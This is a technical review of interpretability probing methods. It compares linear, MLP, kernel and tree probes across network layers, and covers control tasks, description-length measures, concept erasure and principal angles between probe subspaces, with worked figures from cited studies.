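With both probes, word identity becomes harder to read with depth, but the half of the network where most of the loss occurs depends on the probe. Ridge accuracy drops by 0.16 in the first half and 0.07 in the second, while MLP accuracy drops by 0.07 in the first half and 0.25 in the second.

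The MLP probe recovers more than the ridge probe in the middle layers of 18 of the 20 models, so much of the early decline is a loss of linear readability only. In the last layer, ridge does better in 13 of the 20 models, so the MLP's sharp drop there overstates how much information is lost. The MLP's narrow hidden layer may explain this drop.

Comparisons between languages depend even more on the probe. The next table shows the published scores for each language, averaged over its models. Every language except English has six models.

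| Language | Ridge, middle layer | MLP, middle layer | Ridge, last layer | MLP, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| French | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| German | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| Russian | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| Chinese | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Turkish | 0.89 | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.33 |

Turkish keeps the most word identity of any language in the last layer when measured with a ridge probe, but the least when measured with an MLP. Li and Subramani conclude that encoding strength declines most sharply in Turkish and connect this with the language's complex word forms. They describe a fall in ridge accuracy from 0.95 to 0.25, but no such fall appears in their tables, where the ridge average goes from 0.97 a quarter of the way through the network to 0.75 at the end. Turkish also had the smallest dataset, with 20,881 words against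 44,166 to 193,320 for the others, and a shortage of data usually hurts an MLP more than a ridge probe. The tables therefore give little support for an unusually sharp decline in Turkish.

### A contradiction about the nonlinear gap

The 2025 preprint's findings on word identity seemed inconsistent. Its results section reported that MLPs did better than ridge regression and that their performance declined less with depth, but a later analysis reported negative nonlinear gaps of −0.2 to −0.5.

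The published version removes most of the contradiction by defining the gap as a difference in selectivity (accuracy on the real labels minus accuracy on arbitrary ones). An MLP can be more accurate than ridge on the real labels but less selective, if its advantage on the arbitrary labels is even larger. In the middle layer of BERT Base, the MLP's accuracy on word identity is 0.143 higher than ridge's, but its selectivity is 0.065 lower.

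The reported gaps of −0.2 to −0.5 are unreliable because they don't match the published English tables. At the five depths in those tables, the gap for word identity never falls below −0.12, and for most models it lies between 0 and −0.1.

In the first layer of a small model trained only on Turkish, the linear ridge probe identifies the correct lemma for 97.8% of words and the MLP probe for 60.1%, but the MLP probe has higher selectivity (0.175 against −0.002). Ranking probes and layers by selectivity can therefore give a different order from ranking them by accuracy.

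### Fitting problems that come and go with depth

The three low inflection scores show how a probe's optimiser can create a false trend across layers. In the first layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the MLP scored 0.666 and ridge scored 0.913, although the MLP had enough hidden units to match ridge on only eight classes. By a quarter of the way through the model, the MLP scored 0.956. Someone who ran only the MLP would report that the model computes inflection in its first few layers, but more likely the MLP trained badly at one of them. The same problem occurred in the instruction-tuned version of the model, where the MLP scored 0.598 and ridge scored 0.910.

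GPT-2 Small has a similar dip in its last layer. The MLP probe's accuracy on word identity drops from 0.705 at three-quarters depth to 0.075 in the last layer, where the ridge probe still scores 0.530. The MLP probe's accuracy on inflection also drops there, to 0.837.

The size of the activations also changes with depth, which affects some probe families more than others. If the activations at one layer are c times as large as at another but otherwise identical, a ridge probe with a fixed penalty λ behaves as if its penalty were λ/c², and a kernel probe with a fixed width setting γ behaves as if that setting were γc². A forest's predictions don't change.

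The kernel probe is the most sensitive to differences in activation scale between layers. If γ‖x − x′‖² is 1 for a typical pair of examples at an early layer, their similarity is e⁻¹, or about 0.37. If the activations at a later layer are ten times as large, the similarity is e⁻¹⁰⁰, which is effectively zero. The probe then predicts nothing useful, so the concept appears to vanish although only the scale has changed. Mercier and Santin used kernel ridge regression at several depths of image networks. Comparing depths this way requires tuning γ separately at each one or standardising the activations first. The same applies to λ in a linear ridge probe when the penalty is large enough to affect the result.

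### Spatial relations in CLIP

CLIP is a model that maps images and captions into one space. In *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, Garg and Shani asked whether its text encoder keeps track of spatial relations. They generated captions from the annotations of an image database, usually with five short sentences each, and changed one relation per caption, for example from "on" to "beneath". They trained a probe on the original captions to name the relation, then tested it on edited captions of other images. They call the score evaluation-invariant concept stability, or EICS:

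EICS = P(the probe names the new relation) − 1/|C|

Here |C| is the number of possible answers. With 16 relations, guessing scores 0 and a perfect probe scores 0.938. A probe gets no credit if it still outputs the old relation after the edit, which makes EICS stricter than ordinary accuracy.

The linear probe and the MLP both used the activations at the token that marks the end of the caption. The linear probe was logistic regression, and the MLP had two hidden layers, of 256 and 128 units. The table shows their spatial scores, with a probe on simple word counts for comparison.

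| Input to the probe | Linear | MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | −0.001 | 0.020 |
| Layer 2 | 0.045 | 0.214 |
| Layer 4 | 0.111 | 0.177 |
| Layer 6 | 0.107 | 0.165 |
| Layer 8 | 0.070 | 0.111 |
| Layer 10 | 0.057 | 0.053 |
| Layer 11 | 0.049 | 0.061 |
| Layer 12 | 0.066 | 0.086 |
| Word counts | 0.359 | 0.218 |

The linear probe gives a low curve with a slight hump in the middle, which would suggest that CLIP never represented the relation strongly at this token. The MLP gives a clear signal in the early layers that later fades by more than half. A researcher would describe the network differently depending on the probe, although both probes find little signal in the final layers.

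The MLP scores highest at layer 2 and the linear probe at layer 4, but this difference in peak layer is uncertain. The scores come from a single split with 242 test captions, and the MLP classifies only nine more of them correctly at layer 2 than at layer 4. At layer 2, it classifies about 41 more correctly than the linear probe does, a gap that is much less likely to be due to chance. It is therefore safer to conclude that the linear probe misses a good deal of what the MLP finds in the early layers.

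The linear probe may be missing only information about which words the caption contains. The MLP scores 0.214 at layer 2, almost the same as the 0.218 it scores on word counts, which contain no information about how a caption is put together. One would expect the end token to hold a partial record of the caption's words this early in the network, because it has collected some information from the other words but few layers have processed that information.

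To test for more than vocabulary, Garg and Shani swapped the two objects in single-sentence captions, so that "cat on mat" became "mat on cat" and the word counts stayed the same. A probe on CLIP's activations identified the swapped captions with 57.4% accuracy in the last layer and 60.2% in layer 5, its best layer. Guessing would give 50%. The 95% interval for the last layer, 53.5% to 61.0%, includes the layer 5 result, so the peak may be noise. Running the MLP on these pairs at layer 2 would show whether its early advantage includes any information about which object is where.

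For colour, both probes score highest in the last layer, 0.292 for the linear probe and 0.319 for the MLP, so changing the probe doesn't change the layer where colour appears.

The choice of token mattered far more than the choice of probe. When Garg and Shani probed the last layer at the relation word, a linear probe scored 0.930, close to the maximum. At the end token, replacing the linear probe with an MLP raised the score by 0.02. The late layers therefore still contain information that identifies the relation word, though someone who measured the profile only at the end token could easily conclude that they don't.

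### Concepts that are hard for both probes

The position of the signal may also explain some of the failures in a benchmark of whole passages. *POOLBENCH* (Agarwal, 2026) compares 19 methods of pooling, which combines the activations of many tokens into one vector. As a preliminary check, Agarwal averaged each passage's activations and trained linear and MLP probes to detect 17 concepts in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. Each concept had 700 positive and 700 negative training passages.

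The linear probe did poorly on five concepts: causation, contrast, hedging, legal formality and the density of negation. Agarwal reports that both probes scored near chance on these, and that the MLP's AUC was 0.008 to 0.18 lower than the linear probe's. The paper concludes that the models represent these concepts poorly, rather than nonlinearly.

Only causation, contrast and hedging clearly fit this conclusion. Agarwal also lists legal formality and the density of negation among the concepts on which the MLP beat the linear probe by at least 0.03 in all three models, but the same gap can't be both negative and at least 0.03. The MLP's loss of 0.18 is also hard to reconcile with two probes near chance, because if the MLP scored 0.50, the linear probe must have scored 0.68.

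The comparison used only one layer per model, so it also can't show whether an MLP would have found these concepts at another layer. Agarwal chose that layer from three candidates by taking the one with the best average linear-probe score over all 17 concepts. That choice favours the linear probe, and a concept that is hard to detect at every other layer may have its own best layer.

Averaging over tokens may have hidden the signal from both probes. For the five hard concepts, the passages were 300 to 500 tokens long, and the negative ones were rewritten copies of the positive ones with the telltale words removed or replaced. If a concept changes the activations of three tokens out of 400, averaging shrinks the difference to less than 1% of its size at those tokens. Later tokens may pick up some of the difference through attention, so it probably shrinks less than this. Still, CLIP's relation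 words show that a probe can read a concept almost perfectly at one token and barely detect it in a summary of the whole text. Probing the tokens around "because" or "however" at several layers would be a better test of whether the models represent causation and contrast.

### Older comparisons

Earlier work on word forms mostly agrees with Li and Subramani's inflection results. In *Morphosyntactic Probing of Multilingual BERT Models*, Acs, Hamerlik and colleagues (2023) covered 247 tasks in 42 languages and found that the type of probe made little difference. Li and Subramani also cite Dang, Raviv and Galke (2025), who found that linear classifiers matched MLPs on word forms in two multilingual models, mT5 and ByT5. When the linear probe already gets nearly everything right, another probe can't improve accuracy much, so the curve of accuracy across layers is likely to keep a similar shape.

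Sentence structure leaves more room. Hewitt and Manning's probe for parse trees, known as the structural probe, learns a matrix B so that the squared distance

d(i, j) = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

between the activations of two words matches the number of steps between them in the sentence's parse tree. White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, built a version with an RBF kernel, and it recovered the trees better than the linear one in all six languages they tried. Part of the information about sentence structure was therefore out of the linear probe's reach. An improvement of this kind raises the curve, and it would move the peak only if it were much larger at some layers than at others.

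These comparisons suggest that whether the probe family changes the layer profile depends on the property. Ridge and a well-trained MLP give the same profile for inflection, but different profiles for word identity and spatial relations, where the linear probe misses much of the information at some layers.

### Readable at a layer and computed at a layer

Even if every probe gives the same scores across layers, those scores don't show which layer computed the concept, because whatever one layer adds to the residual stream carries over to the next. If layer 3 writes a word's grammatical number into the stream, a probe can read it at layers 4, 5 and 6 for as long as no later update obscures it. The score may even be highest at layer 9, because the updates in between happened to remove interfering information.

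Li and Subramani's probes on the output of the attention heads suggest that much of the information in a middle layer is carried over from earlier layers. In the middle layers, probes for word identity scored roughly 0.2 to 0.4 on that output and 0.6 to 0.9 on the residual stream, so the attention heads were not adding most of this information again at each layer. The comparison leaves out the feed-forward blocks, which also write to the residual stream and might have added some of it again.

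In one case the profile does reveal a computation. Li and Subramani probe a split word at its last piece, and in the first layer the activation there apparently depends on that piece alone. On French, ridge accuracy in this layer is 0.54 for all four Qwen models regardless of size, as expected of models that split words the same way. The MLP scores 0.53 or 0.54. A quarter of the way through the layers, ridge scores between 0.85 and 0.94. The early layers must have brought in information about the other pieces through attention, because no probe could have read it at the last piece before then. When information is missing, two very different probes should get similarly low scores, though they can also both fail for other reasons.

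A rise in a probe's score from one layer to the next usually has more than one possible explanation. Either the network has moved information to the token being probed, or it has rearranged the information into a form that the probe can read. By the data-processing inequality, no layer can add information about the label to the network's state as a whole, because the activations of all tokens at one layer completely determine those at the next.

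A nonlinear probe can detect a concept at an earlier layer than a linear probe does. Suppose a network stores two features by layer 3, and layer 7 computes their exclusive-or and writes it along a separate direction. An MLP probe can predict the exclusive-or from layer 3 onwards by combining the features itself, while a linear probe may succeed only after layer 7. The MLP's early success shows that the two features are available, not that the network has combined them, so the linear probe gives the better clue to where the network computes the exclusive-or.

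That clue is useful only if the network computes the property at all. In Othello-GPT, the linear probe was poor at telling black discs from white ones in every layer, while the MLP probe improved over the first seven. The network was computing whether each disc was "mine" or "yours", and the MLP probe was converting that into colour. The probe's improvement therefore doesn't show that Othello-GPT gradually works out the colour of each disc.

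## What a richer probe's success shows

An MLP probe may be accurate partly because it computed an answer that the network had not, as probably happened with disc colour in Othello-GPT, or because it memorised the labels of words it saw in training. A richer probe family contains more functions that compute or look up the answer, so a richer probe's success is weaker evidence about the network.

### Arbitrary labels for each word

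In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a test for whether a probe memorises its labels. They probed ELMo, an older language model built from recurrent networks, for the part of speech of each word, using 45 tags. For the control task, they drew one tag at random for each word type and gave it to every occurrence of that word, so "dog" might always count as a verb. The network can't have learned these labels, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on these arbitrary ones.

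Even a probe that memorises its training data perfectly scores below 100% on the arbitrary labels, because it has to guess the label of any test word that was not in that data.

They built a similar control for parsing, where the probe picks each word's parent in the sentence's parse tree. They gave each word type one of three arbitrary rules for choosing its parent: pick the word itself, the first word of the sentence or the last. The simplest probe for this task is bilinear and scores a pair of activations as hⱼᵀAhᵢ. The table gives percentages for ELMo's first layer. The MLPs have one hidden layer.

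| Task | Probe | Real labels | Arbitrary labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Parent in the tree | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Parent in the tree | MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

In part-of-speech tagging, replacing the linear probe with the large MLP added 0.1 points on the real labels and 21.6 on the arbitrary ones. The linear probe has about 46,000 weights and the MLP more than a million, so Hewitt and Liang suggest that the gain on the real labels may come from the MLP's extra capacity. In parsing, the MLP's gain of 3.3 points was large enough for them to conclude that a bilinear probe misses some information about syntax.

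They also tried six ways of limiting a probe. The most popular, dropout, switches off random units during training. It lowered the large MLP's selectivity on part of speech from 4.5 to 4.1. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units worked much better and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points.

Low selectivity shows that a probe can memorise, but not that it did so when trained on the real labels. An MLP that could store a tag for every word might still predict the real tags from a simple direction for "noun". Hewitt and Liang looked for more direct evidence in the probes' errors. Their MLPs often tagged singular proper nouns ending in "s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural. The linear probes made this mistake much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLPs combined a sign of plurality with a sign of being a proper noun, though they didn't test this.

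Selectivity also complicates comparisons between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Word identity may be easier to read from the first layer, which would help a probe guess the part of speech even if that layer represented grammar no better than the second.

### The case for the best available probe

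Pimentel and colleagues rejected this whole approach. Hewitt and Liang had asked whether an accurate probe shows that the activations encode linguistic structure or only that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a false dichotomy. They define probing as estimating mutual information, and a probe q underestimates it by

I(T; R) − [H(T) − H_q(T | R)] = E[KL(p(T | R) ‖ q(T | R))]

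The right-hand side is the average KL divergence, which measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones and is never negative. More accurate probabilities make the underestimate smaller, so weakening the probe only makes the estimate worse.

Pimentel and colleagues also object to the control task itself. "Love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, but under the arbitrary labels it always has the same tag. The ideal probe for such a task is a lookup table, so choosing probes by selectivity favours those that are bad at memorising. They see no reason to penalise memorisation, since people have to memorise words to know a language. Despite the errors on words like "Systems", the MLP made fewer mistakes overall, so they think the linear probe is more likely to mislead.

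The inequality is correct, and it settles which probe to use if the aim is to estimate mutual information. But Pimentel and colleagues themselves argue that the true value is known in advance, because the activations determine the sentence. Their own control therefore changes the input instead of the labels. They compare the activation R with a simpler vector c(R), such as the word's fastText vector, and define

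gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R))

Uncertainty about an English word's part of speech was 3.61 bits without any vector, 0.39 with fastText and 0.23 with BERT. BERT's estimated gain over fastText was 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the initial uncertainty, so most of what a probe extracts from BERT about English parts of speech is available from the word alone. For the grammatical relation between two words, the gain was 0.55 bits, or 12%, the largest share in any of the 11 languages.

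*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) later found that controlling the labels and controlling the representation are equivalent, provided the control is random. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether to limit the probe. Pimentel and colleagues concede that people who prefer simple probes may care how easily the network's later layers could extract the information. They recommend that researchers define "ease of extraction" properly, but don't do so themselves.

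### Counting the cost of the probe

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, offer a definition. Imagine a sender who has the activations and their labels, and a receiver who has only the activations. The sender wants to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. If both already had a trained probe p, the message would take

−Σᵢ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

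bits, which is the probe's total cross-entropy. The receiver doesn't have the probe, though, so the full description length must also cover the cost of conveying it.

Voita and Titov measure this cost in two ways. With the variational code, the sender transmits the weights, and the total is

KL(β ‖ α) − E_β[Σᵢ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)]

Here α is a distribution over the weights θ that both sides agree on in advance, and β is the distribution after training. A weight that needs little precision takes few bits to encode, and training removes many hidden units that take more bits to encode than they save.

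The online code avoids transmitting the probe's weights. The sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels without a probe, and the sender and receiver both train the same probe on them. They use it to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue with blocks that roughly double in size. A probe that learns the task from few examples gives a short code.

They tested both codes on Hewitt and Liang's data with an MLP that had two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Layer 0 contains ELMo's word vectors before the network has added any context. Each cell gives the figure for the real labels first, then the figure for the arbitrary ones.

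| ELMo layer | Accuracy (%) | Variational code (kilobits) | Online code (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the arbitrary labels, which depend only on the word, than on the real ones, which also depend on context. The code for the arbitrary labels was still much longer. At layer 1, the real labels took about 0.09 bits per training word to encode, and the arbitrary ones about 0.49. The variational training cut the probe's hidden layers to 55 and 35 units for the real labels, but only to 272 and 260 for the arbitrary ones.

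Description length was also less sensitive than accuracy to the probe's settings. Voita and Titov tried ten combinations of probe depth and width on layer 0. Accuracy was not higher for the real labels in eight of them, but description length was shorter for the real labels in all ten.

Description length still depends on the probe family, the training method and, for the variational code, the choice of α. It is also better at detecting answers the probe has memorised than answers it has computed. In Othello-GPT, a probe needs only two hidden units to work out whether a piece is black or white from "mine" and the player to move, so this calculation should add few bits to the code. Testing a probe on arbitrary labels has the same weakness, because a probe too small to memorise labels for thousands of words can still multiply two features. Neither method would have shown that Othello-GPT doesn't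 use colour.

The three papers also define "encoded" differently. By Pimentel and colleagues' definition, ELMo encodes the arbitrary tags, because its activations identify the word and the word determines the tag. But Hewitt and Liang made up these tags after the network was trained, and they count a probe's success as evidence of encoding only if the probe couldn't easily have learned the task by itself. Voita and Titov treat encoding as a matter of degree, and by their measure ELMo's first layer encodes the real tags far more strongly than the arbitrary ones. Their definition is the most useful for comparing layers or networks, while mutual information, which Pimentel and colleagues use, is the right measure of whether an attacker could recover private data.

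### Atomic mass after linear removal

A researcher who wants to stop a probe from using some known shortcut may try to delete the shortcut from the activations first. Steier (2026), in *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models*, did this with networks that predict the properties of molecules. He wanted to know how much the activations reveal about a molecule's geometry, meaning how its atoms are arranged, apart from its composition, meaning which elements it contains and in what proportions. He therefore removed composition by least squares:

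X_rest = X − Zβ̂, where β̂ = (ZᵀZ)⁻¹ZᵀX

Each row of X is a molecule's activation. The matching row of Z has six numbers: the fractions of carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen, oxygen and fluorine, and the standardised number of atoms.

As a check, Steier tried to predict average atomic mass from what remained, using 2,000 small organic molecules. Average mass is a weighted sum of the element fractions, so he expected no signal. He compared ridge regression with gradient-boosted trees, in which each small tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. The table gives their R².

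| Network | Ridge | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| MACE, pretrained | −0.003 | 0.95 |
| ANI-2x | −0.002 | 0.93 |
| ViSNet | −0.003 | 0.89 |
| SchNet | −0.003 | 0.85 |
| MACE, trained on QM9 | −0.003 | 0.71 |
| DimeNet++ | −0.003 | 0.68 |

The trees found information that was present in the remainder. Steier used cross-validation, so the trees were predicting the masses of molecules outside their training data, and no probe could have scored much above 0 if the remainder had been independent of composition. Steier calls the trees' scores inflated and recommends linear probes for this kind of work, but the mistake was to expect the remainder to be free of composition.

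Steier's own explanation of the result supports this reading: least squares removes only the linear part of composition. Suppose that the nitrogen fraction f is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that one coordinate of the activation equals f². The best straight line through f² is f − 1/6, so the removal leaves

f² − f + 1/6 = (f − ½)² − 1/12

This has zero correlation with f, so ridge regression cannot detect f from it, but it does show how far f is from ½. If another coordinate equals f³, what remains of it will nearly always show whether f is above or below ½. A probe that can combine the two recovers f almost perfectly.

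Another of Steier's results supports the same conclusion. Composition alone linearly explains 0.389 of the variance in the HOMO-LUMO gap, the energy difference between a molecule's highest filled and lowest empty electron orbitals. If the remainder were independent of composition, the two R² values could sum to at most 1, so no probe on the remainder could score above 0.611. An MLP on the remainder from ANI-2x scored 0.784, while ridge scored 0.331. Steier takes the difference as a sign of rich geometric information in a nonlinear form. Some of it may well be geometry, but a score above 0.611 means the MLP is also using information related to composition.

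The removal may even have added information about composition. The formula subtracts a multiple of each molecule's own composition, so the edit depends on the information it is meant to remove. EleutherAI's *Oracle LEACE* warns that an erasure method which uses the true label can increase the information that nonlinear probes can extract. For example, a coordinate might be 1 if a molecule contains nitrogen and 0 if it doesn't. After the subtraction, its value for molecules with nitrogen varies with the exact nitrogen fraction, which the original coordinate didn't contain. We therefore can't tell from the trees' high scores how much of the information came from the network. Ordinary *LEACE* edits each activation without using its label, so it can't add information. Running the same trees after LEACE, and on the unedited activations, would help separate the two sources. Steier used LEACE only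 to check his ranking of the networks.

Memorisation may also have contributed. Of the 2,000 molecules, 1,931 share their chemical formula with at least one other, and molecules with the same formula have the same average mass. The trees could have learned to recognise formulas and recall their masses, much as a language probe can recall a word's tag. The remainder would still have to contain enough information to identify the formula, but that is a different finding from a smooth code for mass. Testing on formulas that were absent from training would distinguish the two explanations.

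Steier also ran a comparison that avoids the problem. He took pairs of molecules with the same formula and trained a linear classifier to predict which had the larger HOMO-LUMO gap. The classifier couldn't use composition, because it is identical within each pair. On the network PaiNN, the classifier was right 94.6% of the time. This is much better evidence of geometric information than a score on a remainder that still contains composition.

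### Erasure against one kernel

If linear removal leaves nonlinear traces of a concept, a kernel method might remove them. Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, using word vectors labelled as male-biased or female-biased. A kernel corresponds to a long list of features computed from the vector, and a linear probe on those features is nonlinear in the original vector. The researchers removed the direction in feature space that best predicted gender, then trained a neural network to turn the original word vectors into new ones whose features matched the edited features.

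Before the erasure, every kernel they tried could predict gender with more than 99% accuracy. The table shows the accuracy afterwards, in percent. The polynomial, RBF and Laplace columns always use different settings from the erasure kernel, even when both kernels are the same type.

| Kernel used for erasure | Same kernel and settings | Polynomial | RBF | Laplace | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
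| Linear | 54 | 98 | 96 | 93 | 97 |
| Polynomial | 59 | 98 | 96 | 93 | 97 |
| RBF | 69 | 98 | 96 | 93 | 97 |
| Laplace | 75 | 98 | 96 | 94 | 97 |

Erasing gender with one kernel mostly prevented probes using that kernel from recovering it, but did almost nothing to stop other nonlinear probes, even those using the same type of kernel with different settings. An MLP with one hidden layer recovered gender 97% of the time, whichever kernel was used for the erasure. Apart from that kernel, the erasure worked only against weaker probes, such as the linear one, which scored between 54% and 65%.

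Ravfogel and colleagues explain that changing a kernel or its settings changes the set of features, so removing a direction from one set may not remove the concept from another. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, add that the erasure blocks only linear probes within the chosen feature space. A probe that applies a further nonlinear function to those features can still succeed. Steier's trees did this using the activations themselves as the features.

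Akbari and colleagues' alternative, Obliviator, repeatedly retrains an encoder to reduce a kernel-based measure of dependence between the activations and the concept. With a suitable kernel, this measure is zero only when the two are independent. They tested Obliviator with several nonlinear probes and used the best score. On BERT, accuracy for gender and race fell close to the level reached by always guessing the larger class, while with the best earlier method it stayed 8 to 14 points above that level. This is much stronger evidence of removal than a failed linear probe. However, it shows only that a limited set of probes failed, and *LEACE* cites earlier work in which newly trained classifiers recovered information that an erasure method had seemed to remove.

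No one can test every probe, so it makes sense to report erasure separately for each probe family. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) gives linear and MLP scores after linear erasure and does not claim complete removal. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) also uses description length, which can rise even when a large probe eventually recovers the concept. Reported by probe family, Steier's remainder contained no linearly decodable information about average mass but a great deal that trees could decode.

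### Checks for an accurate probe

A researcher with a high score from an MLP, kernel or forest probe should run these five checks, and run them on a linear probe as well:

1. Train the probe on arbitrary labels. Fix one label for each item that recurs in the data, such as a word or a chemical formula. If the probe predicts these labels almost as well as the real ones, it has enough capacity to memorise, and the real score needs other support.

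2. Probe an untrained network. Random weights preserve much of the input, and a rich probe can do the rest. Hewitt and Liang's MLP tagged 97.3% of words correctly from ELMo's first layer, but also 97.1% when they replaced ELMo's recurrent layers with an untrained network. Description length can help if the accuracies are this close. In a similar comparison by Voita and Titov, accuracy was 97.8% on the trained network and 95.7% on a random one, while the online code grew from 192 to 294 kilobits.

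3. Probe the raw input, or something close to it, such as word counts, fastText vectors or the element fractions of a molecule. The network has made a property easier to read only if the probe does better on the activations than on this baseline. The MLP's apparent success on spatial relations in an early layer of CLIP looked much less impressive beside its score on word counts.

4. Tune every probe equally, including on the arbitrary labels. Going from 1,000 hidden units to 10 raised the selectivity of Hewitt and Liang's MLP by 12 points, so a comparison between a default MLP and a carefully tuned linear probe may mostly measure the tuning.

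5. Test on items from new sources, such as unseen words, formulas or authors, and break up any correlations in the training data. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, trained linear probes to detect whether restaurant reviews were positive about the service, using data in which opinions of the food and the service agreed 90% of the time. Among the probes on Qwen2.5-7B that were statistically tied for the best AUC, changing only the opinion of the food moved the "service" score by 54% to 83% of the average gap between positive and negative reviews. When food and service were uncorrelated in training, the shift fell to between 2% and 28% for the most accurate probes. Klein didn't test nonlinear probes, but an MLP has at least as many ways to exploit such a correlation.

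## Measurements of the subspaces that accurate probes recover

Two probes can predict a concept equally well from different directions in activation space. This matters to researchers who use those directions for more than prediction. Some add a probe's direction to the activations to change the model's behavior, and some delete it to remove a concept. Others compare the directions for two concepts to judge whether the network represents them separately. These researchers all assume that the probe has found the concept subspace, the set of directions that encodes the concept.

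### How to read directions from each kind of probe

A linear probe for a yes-or-no label has one weight vector, which defines its direction. A linear probe for more classes has one weight vector per class, and its subspace consists of all weighted sums of those vectors. The subspace of a linear probe for 45 parts of speech therefore has at most 45 dimensions, out of the 768 in BERT Base.

An MLP probe first multiplies the activation by a matrix W₁, so directions orthogonal to the span of W₁'s columns can't affect its output. With 64 hidden units, that span can have 64 dimensions, many of which the probe may hardly use. One remedy is to add a linear layer before the MLP to reduce the activation to d numbers. This layer's weights span a subspace of at most d dimensions.

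Gradients give a more general method that works for both MLP and kernel probes. The gradient ∇f(x) of a probe's score f points in the direction in which a small change to the activation x raises the score fastest. Averaging the outer products of these gradients over the data gives a square matrix:

G = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

The eigenvectors of G with large eigenvalues are the directions to which the score is most sensitive. For a linear probe, the gradient is w everywhere, so G = wwᵀ and the method returns w. For a Gaussian kernel probe, the gradient is −2γ Σⱼ αⱼ k(x, xⱼ)(x − xⱼ).

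Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are independent standard normal coordinates and that the probe has learned f = (x₁ + x₂)². Its gradient is 2(x₁ + x₂) times the vector (1, 1). The average gradient is zero because x₁ + x₂ has mean zero, and a linear probe would find nothing. But the outer products of the gradients don't cancel, and their average, G, has the value 8 in all four positions. Its eigenvalue is 16 along (1, 1) and 0 along (1, −1), so G identifies the right direction.

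A forest divides the input space into boxes and makes a constant prediction within each one, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. It instead gives each coordinate an importance, usually the amount by which splits on that coordinate reduced the training error. These importances don't determine a direction. If one label depends on the sign of x₁ + x₂ and another on the sign of x₁ − x₂, the forests for both labels should give the two coordinates equal importance, although the directions are at right angles. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees before training would move nearly all of each forest's importance onto a single coordinate.

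### How many directions an MLP probe needs

Hernandez and Andreas (2021), in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, probed ELMo and BERT with an MLP that had a narrow linear layer in front of it. They trained the layer and the MLP together, tried linear layers of width one and up, and kept the smallest width whose accuracy was within five percentage points of the best. For comparison, they trained linear probes limited to the same number of directions. The table gives accuracy in percent for layer 8 of BERT.

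| Task | Directions | MLP | Linear, same number of directions | Linear, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 7 | 88 | 87 | 91 |
| Grammatical relation between two words | 5 | 90 | 89 | 92 |
| Parent in the parse tree | 13 | 81 | 75 | 80 |
| Part of speech, arbitrary labels | 256 | 75 | 60 | 60 |

Seven directions were nearly enough to predict the real parts of speech, while predicting the arbitrary labels took 256. The MLP clearly outperformed the linear probe only on the parse tree and the arbitrary labels. Hernandez and Andreas conclude that most of the relevant information is linear.

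When they selected individual coordinates instead of arbitrary directions, they needed more than half of BERT's coordinates to stay within five points of the best accuracy. They removed coordinates one at a time, so a smaller set may exist, but a forest probe for part of speech would probably spread its importance over hundreds of coordinates.

Information about a part of speech may also lie outside those seven directions, and a different set of seven might work just as well.

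### Principal angles

Researchers compare two subspaces by their principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. The second is the smallest angle after restricting the search to vectors at right angles to the first pair, and so on, as *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (2023) sets out. If the columns of A and B are orthonormal bases of the two subspaces, the singular values σᵢ of AᵀB give all the angles at once:

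cos θᵢ = σᵢ

For example, suppose one plane contains the x and y axes, and another contains the x axis and a line tilted 30 degrees from the y axis toward the z axis. Their principal angles are 0 degrees, because they share the x axis, and 30 degrees, because of the tilt.

Angles near 90 degrees are normal between random low-rank subspaces in high dimensions. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) reports a mean principal angle of about 88.7 degrees between such subspaces in roughly 4,000 dimensions. The smallest principal angle is lower because it is the angle between the two closest directions, one from each subspace. It is about 85 degrees for two random nine-dimensional subspaces in 4,096 dimensions. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) therefore draws 1,000 pairs of random subspaces of the same sizes and uses the fifth percentile of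 their smallest angles as a baseline.

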